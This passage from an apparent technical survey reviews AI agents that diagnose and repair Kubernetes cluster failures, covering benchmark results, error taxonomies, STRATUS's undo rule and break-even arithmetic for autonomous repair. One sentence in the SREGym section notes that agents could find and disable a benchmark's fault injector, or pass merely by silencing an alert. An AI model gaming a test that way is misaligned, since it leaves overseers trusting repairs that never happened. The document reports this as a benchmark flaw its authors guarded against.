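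An agent can also identify the right service but be wrong about how the failure spread. Suppose a failing disk slows the retailer's orders database. The order-lookup service waits for the database, and the assistant waits for order lookup. The agent correctly blames the database, but claims that it slowed the assistant directly and that the assistant's retries then overloaded order lookup. An engineer who believed this might spend an hour limiting retries.

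Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fault Localization*, use two further scores that expose this error. They draw the failure as a graph, in which the nodes $V$ are the affected services and the edges $E$ are the links along which the fault spread, each with a direction. With a star for the true graph, the scores are

$$\text{Node F1} = \frac{2|V \cap V^{*}|}{|V| + |V^{*}|} \qquad \text{Edge F1} = \frac{2|E \cap E^{*}|}{|E| + |E^{*}|}$$

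Node F1 and Edge F1 both run from 0 to 1. The retailer's agent found all three services and no others, so its Node F1 is $2 \times 3 / (3 + 3) = 1$. It claimed two links, but neither is one of the two true links, so its Edge F1 is $2 \times 0 / (2 + 2) = 0$. Even these scores don't measure whether the agent found that the disk is failing, because they cover only services and the links between them.

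Agents can name a correct service without correctly tracing how the failure happened. On OpenRCA 2.0, a benchmark of 500 cases with the causal steps marked, agents score 76.0% for naming a correct service. According to Zhao and colleagues, the score falls to 61.5% when the agent must also follow a verified path, and to 20.7% when it must find the complete set of root causes. Coding agents can also reach correct answers by luck. *DataTrace* (2026) cites a study of software repairs in which 0.5% to 23.2% of passing runs, depending on the model, had reached the correct patch through a chaotic or unverified process.

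### Five thousand investigations

Lu and colleagues examined the agents' whole investigations, not just their answers. They drew 500 cases at random from RCABench and ran ten combinations of agent and model on each, for 5,000 runs in total. Nine of the combinations used Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus. The tenth used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one of the same agents, to separate the model's effect from that of the agent's design. Of the nine agents, four were general research or coding tools and five were built for root cause analysis.

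| Agent and model | Correct service | Node F1 | Edge F1 | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkDepth.ai, Sonnet | 90.0% | 0.79 | 0.64 | $4.64 |
| Claude Code, Qwen | 79.6% | 0.76 | 0.57 | $0.18 |
| ThinkDepth.ai, Qwen | 79.2% | 0.78 | 0.59 | $0.21 |
| AIQ, Qwen | 77.6% | 0.77 | 0.55 | $0.19 |
| TaskWeaver, Qwen | 65.2% | 0.70 | 0.47 | $0.09 |
| RCLAgent V2, Qwen (specialised) | 53.4% | 0.59 | 0.35 | $0.13 |
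| GoS, Qwen (specialised) | 48.2% | 0.64 | 0.40 | $0.01 |
| OpenRCA's agent, Qwen (specialised) | 46.6% | 0.52 | 0.25 | $0.05 |
| OpsAgent, Qwen (specialised) | 45.8% | 0.65 | 0.42 | $0.01 |
| mABC, Qwen (specialised) | 42.6% | 0.41 | 0.09 | $0.04 |

All four general agents beat all five specialised ones. Lu and colleagues attribute this to design. The best agents keep querying as evidence comes in, while the others follow a fixed plan, stop after a few steps or never query the telemetry at all. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate design. The general agents wrote their own database queries against a common store of telemetry, while the specialised ones kept their original data access. The top three Qwen agents also used at least 1.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per case, while no specialised agent used more than 0.8 million, so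 some of the gap may come from doing more work on each case.

The comparison between models is cleaner because the agent stayed the same. Replacing Qwen with Sonnet in ThinkDepth.ai improved its result by 10.8 percentage points, at about 22 times the cost. Sonnet helped most when the fault had spread furthest. With Qwen, the agent found 85.5% of causes two links away from the alarm but only 57.1% of those five links away. With Sonnet, it found 88.2% and 85.7%.

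In runs that named the right service, though, Sonnet's explanations were hardly better than Qwen's. Edge F1 was 0.67 with Sonnet and 0.66 with Qwen, and no combination scored higher. Even when the best agent is right about where a failure started, its account of how the failure spread has substantial gaps.

The records of each step suggest why the models differ. Sonnet acted on relevant evidence from its previous query in 54.3% of rounds, and Qwen in 24.9%. Both started by scanning for symptoms. Sonnet then checked the resources of particular components, such as the memory of one service, in 82.8% of its runs, while Qwen did so in 16.6% and tended to keep searching logs and traces. Accordingly, Sonnet was far ahead on resource faults (94% to 75%) and about level on faults in web requests (87% to 88%).

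Failed investigations were also longer than successful ones. ThinkDepth.ai with Qwen averaged 51 rounds when its answer was wrong and 43 when it was right. An engineer might therefore treat an unusually long investigation as a weak sign that the answer is wrong, and letting the agent run longer probably won't help.

### Where the reasoning fails

Two of the researchers then examined all 154 failed runs of ThinkDepth.ai, 50 with Sonnet and 104 with Qwen. They compared what the agent had queried and concluded in each run with the evidence needed for a correct diagnosis. Each researcher labelled the runs independently, using a fixed list of errors, and their labels were identical for 144 runs. A run could contain several errors.

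| Error | Sonnet's failed runs | Qwen's failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence the agent never gathered** | | |
| No comparison with the healthy period before the incident | 26.0% | 51.9% |
| No check of the traces for a link it claimed between two services | 54.0% | 68.3% |
| No query about the resources or restarts of a named component | 34.0% | 63.5% |
| No check whether other services showed the same anomaly | 2.0% | 25.0% |
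| No closer look at the single pod, address or metric that was failing | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| No check that the cause came before the symptom | 4.0% | 8.7% |
| **Evidence it misread** | | |
| Took silence or missing data as a sign of health | 30.0% | 44.2% |
| Took the loudest anomaly for the cause | 42.0% | 32.7% |
| Misread what a record meant, for example blaming the caller for the called service's fault | 86.0% | 61.5% |
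| **Reasoning that went beyond the evidence** | | |
| Kept an early hypothesis despite later contradictions | 28.0% | 34.6% |
| Invented a condition outside the permitted set | 82.0% | 20.2% |
| Gave up on a data source after an error or an empty result | 0% | 12.5% |

A slow service is easy to confuse with the service that calls it. If the assistant waits nine seconds for order lookup, the assistant's own record shows a nine-second operation, and a careless reader could conclude that the assistant itself is slow.

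The percentages are shares of failed runs, and Sonnet failed less than half as often as Qwen. Sonnet's 86% is 43 runs out of 500, and Qwen's 61.5% is 64. Counted in runs, Sonnet made every error in the table less often than Qwen except one. It invented a condition outside the permitted set in 41 failed runs, compared with 21 for Qwen. Lu and colleagues attribute this to hallucination, in which a model makes something up and presents it as fact. The answer format may also be partly responsible, since an agent could describe a real problem in words the test doesn't accept.

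Qwen mostly failed because it hadn't looked at the relevant data, so an engineer reviewing its report should check which data it left out. When Sonnet failed, it usually had better evidence but drew the wrong conclusion from it. This is harder to spot because the report will cite real measurements.

To test whether the list of errors was useful in practice, the researchers built DiagGuard, a set of prompts and tools for an existing agent. It gives the agent a profile of the available data before the first query, a list of checks before the investigation and another check before the final answer. They tried it in fourteen combinations of agent, model and test set that they had not used to compile the list. Accuracy rose in all fourteen, by 3.5 to 35.1 points.

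DiagGuard mostly improved the gathering of evidence. On one of the new test sets, the share of runs with an unchecked link between services fell from 57.3% to 44.7%, while misread records did not change significantly (11.8% to 13.6%). Another group, Kim and colleagues, had concluded from runs with five models on OpenRCA that prompts alone don't fix the most common errors. Both results can be true if a checklist can make an agent look in more places but can't make it interpret what it finds correctly.

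The fourteen combinations also show that a score on one benchmark does little to predict the score on another. ThinkDepth.ai with ByteDance's Doubao model found the faulty service in only 43.5% of 400 incidents from a different online shop, and in 52.5% with DiagGuard. The researchers ran this test five times. Without DiagGuard, the agent was right at least once on 62.3% of the incidents, so its results on many of them varied between attempts.

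### ARGUS on a live cluster

Lu and colleagues tested agents on recorded data from demonstration systems, and no working engineer read the results. In *ARGUS*, Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner (2026) ran a much smaller study that did involve engineers. Working with an anonymous industrial partner, they connected Claude Sonnet 4.6 to a live Kubernetes cluster through four read-only MCP servers for cluster state, metrics, logs and the company's messaging system. When an alert arrives in the team's Slack channel, ARGUS investigates and posts a report underneath with a cause, the evidence and recommended fixes.

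The test ran ARGUS once on each of ten faults injected into a cluster that mirrored the partner's development environment. Two raters scored every report, and a practising on-call engineer settled their disagreements and corrected some scores they had agreed on. Full marks for the cause required the exact mechanism, such as the specific image tag that didn't exist, and full marks for the fix required something an engineer could carry out as written.

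| Injected fault | Cause | Evidence | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application returning many errors | Partial | Partial | Not met |
| Missing copies: image tag doesn't exist | Full | Full | Not met |
| Autoscaler stuck at its maximum | Full | Full | Full |
| Scheduled job failed | Full | Full | Full |
| Machine stopped reporting to the cluster | Full | Partial | Full |
| Storage volume filling up | Full | Full | Full |
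| Pod crashing repeatedly | Partial | Full | Partial |
| Missing copies: health check always fails | Full | Full | Full |
| Copy of a message store out of step with the original | Full | Partial | Full |
| Missing copies: invalid option in a command | Full | Full | Full |

Senja and colleagues report that ARGUS named the correct cause in all ten cases. Under their stricter rubric, eight answers were correct and two were partly correct. For the crashing pod, for instance, ARGUS identified the pod but did not fully explain the failure, because it missed a reference to a configuration object in the pod's description.

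The three cases of missing copies are the most convincing. All three triggered the same alert but had different faults, and ARGUS found the right one each time. It couldn't have distinguished the cases by the alert's name, so it must have used the evidence it retrieved.

Ten runs are too few to establish a reliable rate. An agent that is right only 74% of the time would get all ten right about 5% of the time ($0.74^{10} \approx 0.05$). In nine of the ten cases, ARGUS's prompt included a similar past incident and a matching written procedure, so a fault new to the company might have been harder to diagnose.

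### Engineers trusted the diagnosis and questioned the fix

Senja and colleagues then showed some of the reports to six on-call engineers at the partner. All six used the diagnosis to form their first hypothesis but had doubts about the recommended fixes. One would have completely trusted a report without fixes, because "it would only be telling me what is happening, not what to do".

The rubric supports this less strongly than the interviews do. Eight diagnoses and seven fixes got full marks, a negligible difference in a sample of ten, but two fixes failed outright and no diagnosis did. For the nonexistent image tag, ARGUS diagnosed the fault correctly but recommended a command for Amazon's image registry, although the image came from Docker Hub. Larger tests show the same pattern. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) cites a study called R2Act in which between 39.5% and 62.0%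 of correctly diagnosed incidents still received an invalid recovery action.

ARGUS puts a confidence label on each report, using a fixed rule based on how many tool calls succeeded and how many kinds of background material were available. In an early version the model rated its own confidence, but its ratings varied between runs of the same case. Two of the engineers found the label useful, while three ignored it under stress or thought it harmful. One worried that a high-confidence label early on would send the team in the wrong direction.

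The published figures give some reason for that worry. Seven of the ten reports qualify for "Very High" under the rule, including both with partly wrong diagnoses. The other three qualify only for "High" because some tool calls failed, yet all three got full marks for the cause. Three cases are too few to prove much, but the label measures how smoothly the investigation went, and a reader under pressure will take it to mean that the diagnosis is right.

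ARGUS helped engineers most when they worked outside their own area. Engineers estimated that it saved them twenty to thirty minutes on the unfamiliar messaging system and two to five minutes on routine Kubernetes alerts. These estimates come from employees of a company that helped build ARGUS. None of the six engineers wanted it to act fully autonomously.

### Harder tests and newer scores

Agents scored much lower on OpenRCA, published in 2025. The best agent at the time solved 11.34% of the benchmark's 335 failures, which come with more than 68 GB of telemetry. Each case requires the agent to identify the faulty component, the reason for the fault, the time it began (to within a minute), or some combination of these. A case counts as solved only if every required answer is correct.

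Scores have risen since, but unevenly. Gopal and Krishnan (2026), in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, reran the benchmark's own agent with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. It solved 29.41% of the cases from a telecoms system, 27.94% from a bank, and 16.67% and 11.43% from two deployments of an online marketplace. Earlier reported scores for RCAFlow, which turns troubleshooting documents into step-by-step workflows, ranged from 34.46% to 47.06% with DeepSeek-V3. Without RCAFlow's knowledge base, they fell to between 10.14% and 15.69%.

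Gopal and Krishnan tested the value of such knowledge by having a model study the known answers from one marketplace deployment and write rules for telling its faults apart. With those rules, their agent's score on the other deployment rose from 14.10% to 35.90%. This result gives some independent support to Libman's argument that agents mainly lack context, though the rules came from labelled incidents, which many companies don't have.

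Their agent was also instructed to favour the earliest anomaly as the cause, on the grounds that causes come before effects. Deleting this instruction raised the score from 14.10% to 24.36% in a single run. They suspect that many recordings begin while the system is still recovering from the previous injected fault, so the earliest anomaly belongs to a different failure.

In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) examined where agents fail on such data. They tested six models on OpenRCA and a second dataset and catalogued 16 kinds of reasoning failure, some of which predict a wrong answer.

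ITBench, also from 2025, tests agents on live systems, and 42 of its 94 scenarios concern service reliability. Zhao and colleagues describe the reported success rates as low. ITBench's successor for diagnosis, ITBench-AA (2026), has 59 tasks in which the agent must find the cause of a fault from recorded evidence.

ORCA-bench (2026), by Gong and colleagues, is closer to on-call work. In 195 of its 1,079 tasks nothing is wrong, so an agent that always names a cause will fail those. The other tasks vary in how specific the initial report is, how soon somebody noticed the problem and whether several faults occur together. According to Fu and colleagues, the weakest model invented an implausible cause in 40% of its reports. Zhao and colleagues report that access to the source code changes every score on the benchmark, which is another reason to check what each agent could see before comparing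 their results.

The cases without a fault matter because monitoring produces false alarms. Suppose one alert in five is false, and an agent names the right cause for 80% of real failures. If it also names a cause for every false alarm, only 64% of its reports are right.

Fu and colleagues built Incident-Arena, a benchmark of 20 tasks that combine diagnosis with repair on live applications. The best agent succeeded in 64.3% of its attempts. Some attempts failed only at the repair stage, so the rate of correct diagnosis was probably higher.

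### From a benchmark to a production incident

The agent that scored 90.0% on RCABench is unlikely to explain nine in ten of the retailer's outages, because the benchmark uses injected faults. An injected fault usually starts at a definite moment in a system that was healthy just before, whereas the memory leak in order lookup built up over 19 hours. Zhao and colleagues list gradual failures, several faults at once, failures caused by policies and failures outside the organisation as cases that injected faults represent poorly. Newer benchmarks are designed to narrow this gap. SREGym, for example, adds background noise and failures that persist after their trigger has gone.

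In production, the cause may also lie outside the systems the agent can access. An engineer at ARGUS's partner described a real incident in which ARGUS correctly reported that the cluster couldn't download an image. A clean-up policy in the company's Amazon account had deleted the image, but ARGUS had no access to that account, and its report didn't indicate that it was incomplete. A benchmark built from a single cluster rarely contains such a case, because the researchers inject faults into the system they are recording.

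Models may also have seen the test systems before. Train Ticket is open source, so its code and descriptions of its faults may be in the training data. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that it affects the agents they compare equally. If so, the ranking would be unaffected, but the absolute scores could be too high.

Replaying real incidents avoids artificial faults but introduces hindsight, because somebody has already decided that an incident took place, when it took place and which telemetry to keep. OpenRCA tells every agent which half-hour contains the failure, and Gopal and Krishnan also told their own agent whether to look for one cause or two. An engineer responding to a live incident has neither piece of information. The archive also lacks incidents that nobody noticed or managed to explain, which are likely to be the hard ones.

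A small hint about where to look can make a method much more accurate. Gopal and Krishnan tested a simple method that picks the components with the largest anomalies. The right component was among its top three in 64.3% of cases when they specified which set of metrics to search, and in 14.3% when they didn't.

Benchmark scores can also understate how well a well-equipped agent would do in production. An agent in a benchmark usually knows nothing about the organisation, can't ask a colleague what changed yesterday and can't take new measurements because it is working from recorded data. Scoring can also be strict. OpenRCA doesn't count a case as solved if the agent finds the right component and fault but misses the starting time by two minutes, which an engineer would hardly mind. Nobody can tell from the score alone whether it overstates or understates an agent's ability overall, so benchmarks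 are fairly good for comparing two agents on similar data but poor at predicting how often either will be right at a particular company.

The retailer can correct for some of this in its own test. It should include a few false alarms among the twenty failures, and at least one failure whose cause lies outside the cluster, where the right answer is that the available evidence is not enough to identify the cause. It should give the agent only the original alert, without the time window the engineers worked out later. It should run each case several times and score the cause, the explanation and the proposed fix separately.

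## STRATUS: repairing a cluster and undoing repairs that fail

STRATUS repairs a cluster without asking anyone, whereas ARGUS only recommends a repair for an engineer to carry out. Researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, Tsinghua University and IBM built STRATUS and tested it on live test clusters with injected faults. In *STRATUS*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) describe the risk of making things worse as a main barrier to letting agents act on important systems. They therefore let the agent try a repair and undo it if it fails.

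### From detection to undo

STRATUS divides the work among four agents that handle detection, diagnosis, mitigation and undo. An ordinary program decides which agent runs next, and the language models decide only what to do during their turn.

Suppose the retailer's order-lookup service stops responding because somebody entered the wrong network port. The detection agent reads the telemetry, reports a failure and records the state of the system. The diagnosis agent starts from that record and uses a tool that lists the last service each failed request reached, so it doesn't have to search the whole cluster. The diagnosis agent then passes a suspected location and cause to the mitigation agent, which plans a repair, breaks it into commands and runs them.

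STRATUS then checks whether the alert has cleared, users' requests succeed, and the pods and disks are healthy. If any check fails, the undo agent reverses the commands, newest first. The mitigation agent then tries again, using a written reflection on the failed attempt and a list of the remaining problems. It can retry up to nine times.

The detection and diagnosis agents have read-only access. The mitigation agent describes each command in plain English, and a tool translates it for kubectl. Other software then checks the command against a list of prohibited actions, which include deleting a namespace (a partition of the cluster, with everything in it), opening an interactive terminal and chaining several commands together. Where Kubernetes supports it, a dry run shows the effect of a command without changing anything. Without these checks, 10.5% of the commands from OpenAI's GPT-4o would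 have left the system hanging. Unlike Cluster Doctor's written instructions, this filter works even when the model misjudges a command, but it catches only the actions on its list.

STRATUS keeps a stack of records, each containing a command, the resource it changed and that resource's earlier state. The undo agent works down this stack, so it has very little to decide.

### The condition for keeping a repair

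The highest authority level in Zhao and colleagues' scale requires reversible actions. Chen and colleagues turn that requirement into an exact rule called transactional no-regression. STRATUS treats a group of commands as a transaction, a term from databases, where a transfer between two accounts either completes or leaves both unchanged. STRATUS keeps a transaction only if the system ends no worse than it began, and otherwise undoes the whole group.

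"Worse" needs a measure. Chen and colleagues define the severity of a state $s$ as

$$\mu(s) = w_1|A| + w_2|V| + w_3|L|$$

where $A$ is the set of active alerts, $V$ the set of broken service-level agreements (promises to customers about speed or availability) and $L$ the set of unhealthy machines. The weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ are positive numbers. If the entire system is down, a state written $\bot$, the severity is infinite.

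Let $s_{\text{pre}}$ be the state before a transaction, $s_{\text{post}}$ the state after it and $U$ the undo. The rule is

$$\text{commit if } s_{\text{post}} \neq \bot \ \text{ and } \ \mu(s_{\text{post}}) \le \mu(s_{\text{pre}}); \quad \text{otherwise apply } U, \text{ where } U(s_{\text{post}}) = s_{\text{pre}}$$

It follows by induction that the severity between transactions never exceeds $b$, the severity when the failure began. The severity starts at $b$, and reading telemetry doesn't change it. A committed transaction ends at or below the level where it started, and an aborted one returns to that level.

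Severity may still rise during a transaction. In one of the paper's examples, an agent empties a faulty machine, severity rises from 12 to 18 and then falls to 9, and STRATUS keeps the result. In another, an agent installs a bad container image, severity rises from 15 to 24 and then 30, and STRATUS undoes the change, which returns severity to 15.

Whoever sets the weights decides which harms an agent may trade for others. Suppose the retailer gives each alert a weight of 1 and each broken agreement a weight of 5, and the assistant has eight alerts and no broken agreements. A repair clears six alerts but slows the assistant enough to break one agreement. The severity falls from 8 to $2 + 5 = 7$, so STRATUS keeps a change that customers would call a failure. If the agreement had a weight of 10, the severity would rise to 12 and STRATUS would undo the repair.

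The formula also doesn't count harm, such as lost data or a new security hole, that doesn't trigger an alert, break an agreement or disable a machine. It measures only the present, so doubling the memory limit of a service that leaks memory would pass easily.

### A storage repair that took two attempts

Chen and colleagues publish the full record of one run. The researchers had redeployed a hotel-booking application without its storage classes, the settings Kubernetes uses to create disks. The database pods waited for disks that were never created, and the services that needed the databases kept crashing.

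The agent first blamed Consul, a healthy component that helps services find one another. After the benchmark rejected that answer, the agent found that a storage class was missing and created it. But it chose Amazon's component for creating disks, which the test cluster didn't have, so the disks still didn't appear. The undo agent then deleted the faulty class. Kubernetes doesn't let users change that component in an existing storage class, so the faulty class would have blocked a correct one with the same name.

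On the second attempt, the agent listed the working storage classes, copied their settings and created all six missing ones. The application recovered a few minutes later. The agent had also restarted Consul, but this had no effect.

STRATUS was stricter here than its own rule. An unusable storage class probably wouldn't have raised the severity, so STRATUS could have kept it under the rule. The undo agent removed it because the application still wasn't working. This policy is sensible for an agent that is about to try again, but it also discards partial improvements.

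### The assumptions on a real cluster

The proof assumes that only one agent writes at a time, that the undo restores the earlier state exactly, and that no transaction has more than $K$ commands (Chen and colleagues set $K$ to 20). STRATUS can enforce the first and third assumptions on its own agents, but a production cluster contains much that it doesn't control.

A lock prevents STRATUS's agents from writing at the same time, but it doesn't stop anyone else from making changes. On the retailer's cluster, the autoscaler changes the number of pods, Argo CD restores the configuration recorded in the repository, and engineers run their own commands, especially during an outage. If an engineer blocks a flood of malicious traffic while STRATUS is restarting pods, the severity falls and STRATUS keeps a restart that did nothing. If legitimate traffic surges instead, the severity rises and STRATUS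 may undo a repair that was working. The undo could also erase an engineer's change to the same deployment, because it restores the state from before either change.

Exact undo is realistic for much of what Kubernetes manages, because STRATUS can restore the old declaration and the control loops then change the cluster to match it. But the declaration of a disk doesn't include the data on it. If an agent deletes a database's claim to its disk, many clusters delete the disk too, and restoring the claim creates an empty disk. STRATUS tries to prevent this by rejecting destructive commands or making them reversible, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues concede that their rules may not catch every destructive action.

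No undo can recall messages that have already left the cluster. If a restart makes the order system process part of its queue twice, some customers get a second confirmation email and perhaps a second charge. The retailer can apologise and refund the money, but those are new actions that somebody has to design for each case. Chen and colleagues list external interactions among the things a simple undo doesn't cover.

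An agent may not know whether there is anything to undo, because a change can go through while its confirmation gets lost. *UndoBench* (2026) tests how well tool-using agents recover from faults, using pairs of runs, one normal and one with an added fault. On its 12 test tasks, agents completed 83.5% of the normal runs, but in those pairs they recovered from the fault only 46.7% of the time. These agents had to work out the recovery themselves, so the figure doesn't apply directly to STRATUS and its stack. In a scripted trial on two tasks, a query that checked whether the change had gone through prevented a needless repeat in all 40 simulated cases.

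Harm can also occur before the undo. The proof covers "externally visible" states, meaning those visible to STRATUS's other agents, but customers also experience the states in between, including the severity of 30 in the bad-image example. The 20-command limit doesn't contain this harm very well, because one command can stop all eight copies of the assistant, and each copy then has to reload its model weights. If a command takes down the API server, the rule requires an undo, but the undo agent needs that server to carry it out.

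### Repair tasks in AIOpsLab and ITBench

AIOpsLab comes from Microsoft Research. *RIVA* (2026), a study of configuration drift, describes it as a framework that deploys applications made of many small services, injects faults, generates user traffic and exports telemetry. AIOpsLab's 13 repair tasks include a wrong network port, a service scaled to zero copies, pods assigned to a machine that doesn't exist and a database that has revoked a user's access. ITBench supplied another 18, where success depends mainly on whether the alerts have stopped.

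Chen and colleagues ran STRATUS with GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o-mini and Meta's Llama 3.3. They compared it with each benchmark's reference agent and, on AIOpsLab, with two other agents, Flash and ReAct. The ITBench reference scores come from the benchmark's original publication.

| Agent and model | Tasks repaired | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AIOpsLab (13 tasks)** | | | |
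| STRATUS, GPT-4o | 69.2% | 13.5 min | $0.88 |
| Reference agent, GPT-4o | 46.2% | 3.7 min | $0.21 |
| Flash, GPT-4o | 38.5% | 2.6 min | $0.15 |
| ReAct, GPT-4o | 23.1% | 0.8 min | $0.11 |
| STRATUS, Llama 3.3 | 23.1% | 24.8 min | $0.36 |
| Reference agent, Llama 3.3 | 15.4% | 1.6 min | $0.04 |
| STRATUS, GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 59.3 min | $0.04 |
| Reference agent, GPT-4o-mini | 7.7% | 1.0 min | under $0.01 |
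| **ITBench (18 tasks)** | | | |
| STRATUS, GPT-4o | 50.0% | 28.7 min | $6.11 |
| Reference agent, GPT-4o | 9.2% | 4.2 min | not reported |
| STRATUS, Llama 3.3 | 28.0% | 42.8 min | $0.76 |
| Reference agent, Llama 3.3 | 5.7% | 7.3 min | not reported |
| STRATUS, GPT-4o-mini | 19.4% | 64.6 min | $9.38 |

STRATUS did better with every model that has a comparison, but the margins on AIOpsLab are small in absolute terms. With GPT-4o, it repaired nine tasks and the reference agent repaired six. The result also depends on temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. The table uses a temperature of zero. At the four higher temperatures that Chen and colleagues tried, STRATUS repaired between 33.3% and 56.4% of tasks.

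STRATUS failed four tasks on AIOpsLab. Three were among the five tasks about database accounts and permissions, and the fourth involved a misconfigured application. It completed the other two database tasks and all seven remaining tasks, which involved ports, scheduling, scaling, storage and a wrong program file.

The ITBench result is much weaker than it looks. In eight of the tasks, the injected fault disappears when the affected pod restarts, because the fault injector doesn't recognise the replacement pod. STRATUS solved those eight by restarting pods one after another. It repaired only one of the other ten tasks. Chen and colleagues report this and acknowledge that restarts may not fix lasting faults such as misconfigurations.

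STRATUS with GPT-4o also raised false alarms in all three of AIOpsLab's separate detection tasks where nothing was wrong. An agent with write access might then start repairing a healthy cluster. Transactional no-regression is useful here because STRATUS would treat any change that raises an alert as making the cluster worse, and undo it.

### What happened without undo

Chen and colleagues then removed parts of STRATUS to see which ones mattered, again with GPT-4o.

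| Version of STRATUS | AIOpsLab | ITBench |
|---|---|---|
| Retries, with undo between attempts | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| Retries, without undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |
| One attempt only | 15.4% | 11.1% |

On AIOpsLab, STRATUS repaired nine tasks with undo and three without it. Without undo, failed repairs left behind changes, such as the faulty storage class, that interfered with later repairs. On ITBench, undo made no difference to the success rate. Restarting a pod leaves little to clean up, and STRATUS usually noticed its other mistakes, such as an invented image name, and corrected them on the next attempt.

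When limited to one attempt, STRATUS repaired two AIOpsLab tasks, fewer than any of the three rival agents using the same model. Its advantage on this benchmark comes from retrying on a clean system, with a check after each attempt to decide whether to stop. The experiment doesn't show how well the reference agent would have done with the same undo and retries.

### Newer models and noisier clusters

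In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) tested STRATUS with models newer than GPT-4o on 90 problems, alongside the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Several of the researchers had also worked on STRATUS. They hid the fault injector from the agents, since in AIOpsLab and ITBench an agent can find it and switch it off. They also checked whether the fault itself had gone, so an agent couldn't pass just by silencing an alert. Each agent attempted every problem three times on a quiet cluster and three times with noise, meaning brief, unrelated disturbances such as a pod that crashes and recovers.

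| Agent and model | Repaired, quiet | Repaired, noisy | Diagnosed and repaired, quiet | Diagnosed and repaired, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRATUS, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 61.1% | 54.8% | 39.6% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.6% | 76.3% | 60.7% | 53.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 63.7% | 61.9% | 53.3% | 45.9% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 41.9% | 27.4% | 26.7% |

Clark and colleagues credit undo and retry for STRATUS's first place on the quiet cluster, although Claude Code, with the same model, had only eight fewer successful runs out of 270. A strong model therefore seems to make up for most of what undo adds to the success rate. But the success rate doesn't measure the damage from failed repairs, and limiting that damage is the main purpose of transactional no-regression.

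Noise lowered the score of STRATUS with Sonnet by 17 percentage points and hardly affected Claude Code. One possible reason is that STRATUS assumes nothing else changes the system. If an unrelated pod crashes while STRATUS is checking its work, the check fails and STRATUS may undo a good repair. Clark and colleagues don't test this explanation, but they find that all the agents tend to pursue the first plausible anomaly, which may be noise.

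Agents often repaired a failure they had misdiagnosed. On the quiet cluster, STRATUS with Sonnet succeeded in 89.2% of runs when its diagnosis was right and in 61.5% when it was wrong. Sometimes a standard remedy for the symptom was enough. In other runs, the agent saw that the failure persisted and tried something else. It averaged 3.82 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.88 after a right one.

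Unfamiliar kinds of failure were harder to repair. STRATUS with Sonnet repaired 83.3% of the problems from older benchmarks, but only 59.0% of the 13 problems of a new kind, and 30.8% of those same 13 with noise. When a disk returned intermittent read errors, STRATUS and Claude Code attributed the errors to the application in every run and never proposed examining the disk.

Evidence from production is more limited. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a study that maps research in this field, cites a figure of 7.1% agent-induced errors for DualLane, an operations agent, after more than a year of use. It notes that every such report comes from the operator that built the agent, and that nobody has independently replicated the results.

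### How often a repair has to be right

Whether 60% or 80% is good enough depends on what a wrong repair costs. Suppose a correct repair saves $B$ minutes of outage, a wrong one costs $C$ minutes, and the agent is right with probability $p$. Letting it act saves time on average if $pB > (1-p)C$, which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{C}{B + C}$$

Using invented figures for the retailer, a correct repair saves 30 minutes and a wrong one loses 240. To break even, the agent has to be right in $240/270$, or 89%, of cases. If undo reduces the loss from a wrong repair to 20 minutes, the threshold falls to $20/50$, or 40%. A team could then comfortably justify an agent that is right 60% of the time, which it couldn't do without undo.

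However, the benefit depends on the undo working. If it succeeds nine times in ten and each failure loses the full 240 minutes, a wrong repair loses $0.9 \times 20 + 0.1 \times 240 = 42$ minutes on average, and the threshold rises to 58%. If it succeeded only 46.7% of the time, like the recoveries in *UndoBench*, the threshold would be 82%, and most of the benefit would be gone. An unnoticed error also loses the full 240 minutes, because nothing triggers the undo.

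The threshold applies to each attempt separately, which matters for an agent that succeeds by retrying. On AIOpsLab, 15% of STRATUS's first attempts worked. An attempt with that chance of success isn't worth making if each failure wastes 20 minutes. It is worth making at three minutes, where the threshold is 9%, but falls just short at six minutes, where the threshold is 17%. STRATUS's single attempts took little more than a minute on average, but in the storage example the final check waited five minutes for the application to settle. Retrying therefore makes sense only where failed attempts are quick and do little harm before the undo.

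The calculation fails for irreversible actions, because undo can't reduce the harm they do and $C$ may be enormous. If the retailer values its customers' order history at 600,000 minutes of work, the agent can be wrong in at most one of about 20,000 cases. Neither 13 tasks nor 90 are enough to establish that. Even with no errors, it would take about 60,000 independent trials to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is that low.

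An average is also the wrong measure when a single mistake may be irreversible. Thousands of repairs that each save half an hour don't make up for a retailer losing its only copy of the order history, and some losses, such as a customer's private photographs, can't sensibly be measured in minutes. The retailer should not let the agent take any action that could cause such a loss, however high its success rate on everything else.

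## Keeping AI training and inference clusters running

When a failure interrupts AI training, most of the loss is computing time, which no rollback can recover. Engineers automated recovery on training clusters before they had language-model agents, so an agent has to improve on programs that already work well. Inference, which means serving a finished model to customers, has a shorter history and more unusual failures.

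### A failure every three hours

Meta published unusually detailed records of training Llama 3, its largest model of 2024, on 16,384 GPUs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days. Meta had planned 47 of them, for tasks such as firmware upgrades. The other 419 were unexpected, or one every 186 minutes on average. Meta attributed about 78% of those to confirmed or suspected hardware faults, mostly in the GPUs.

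The individual parts were not especially unreliable. If each of $N$ GPUs causes an interruption every $m$ hours on average, and failures are independent, the whole job is interrupted every $m/N$ hours on average. In the Llama 3 run, each GPU caused an average of one interruption every 5.8 years.

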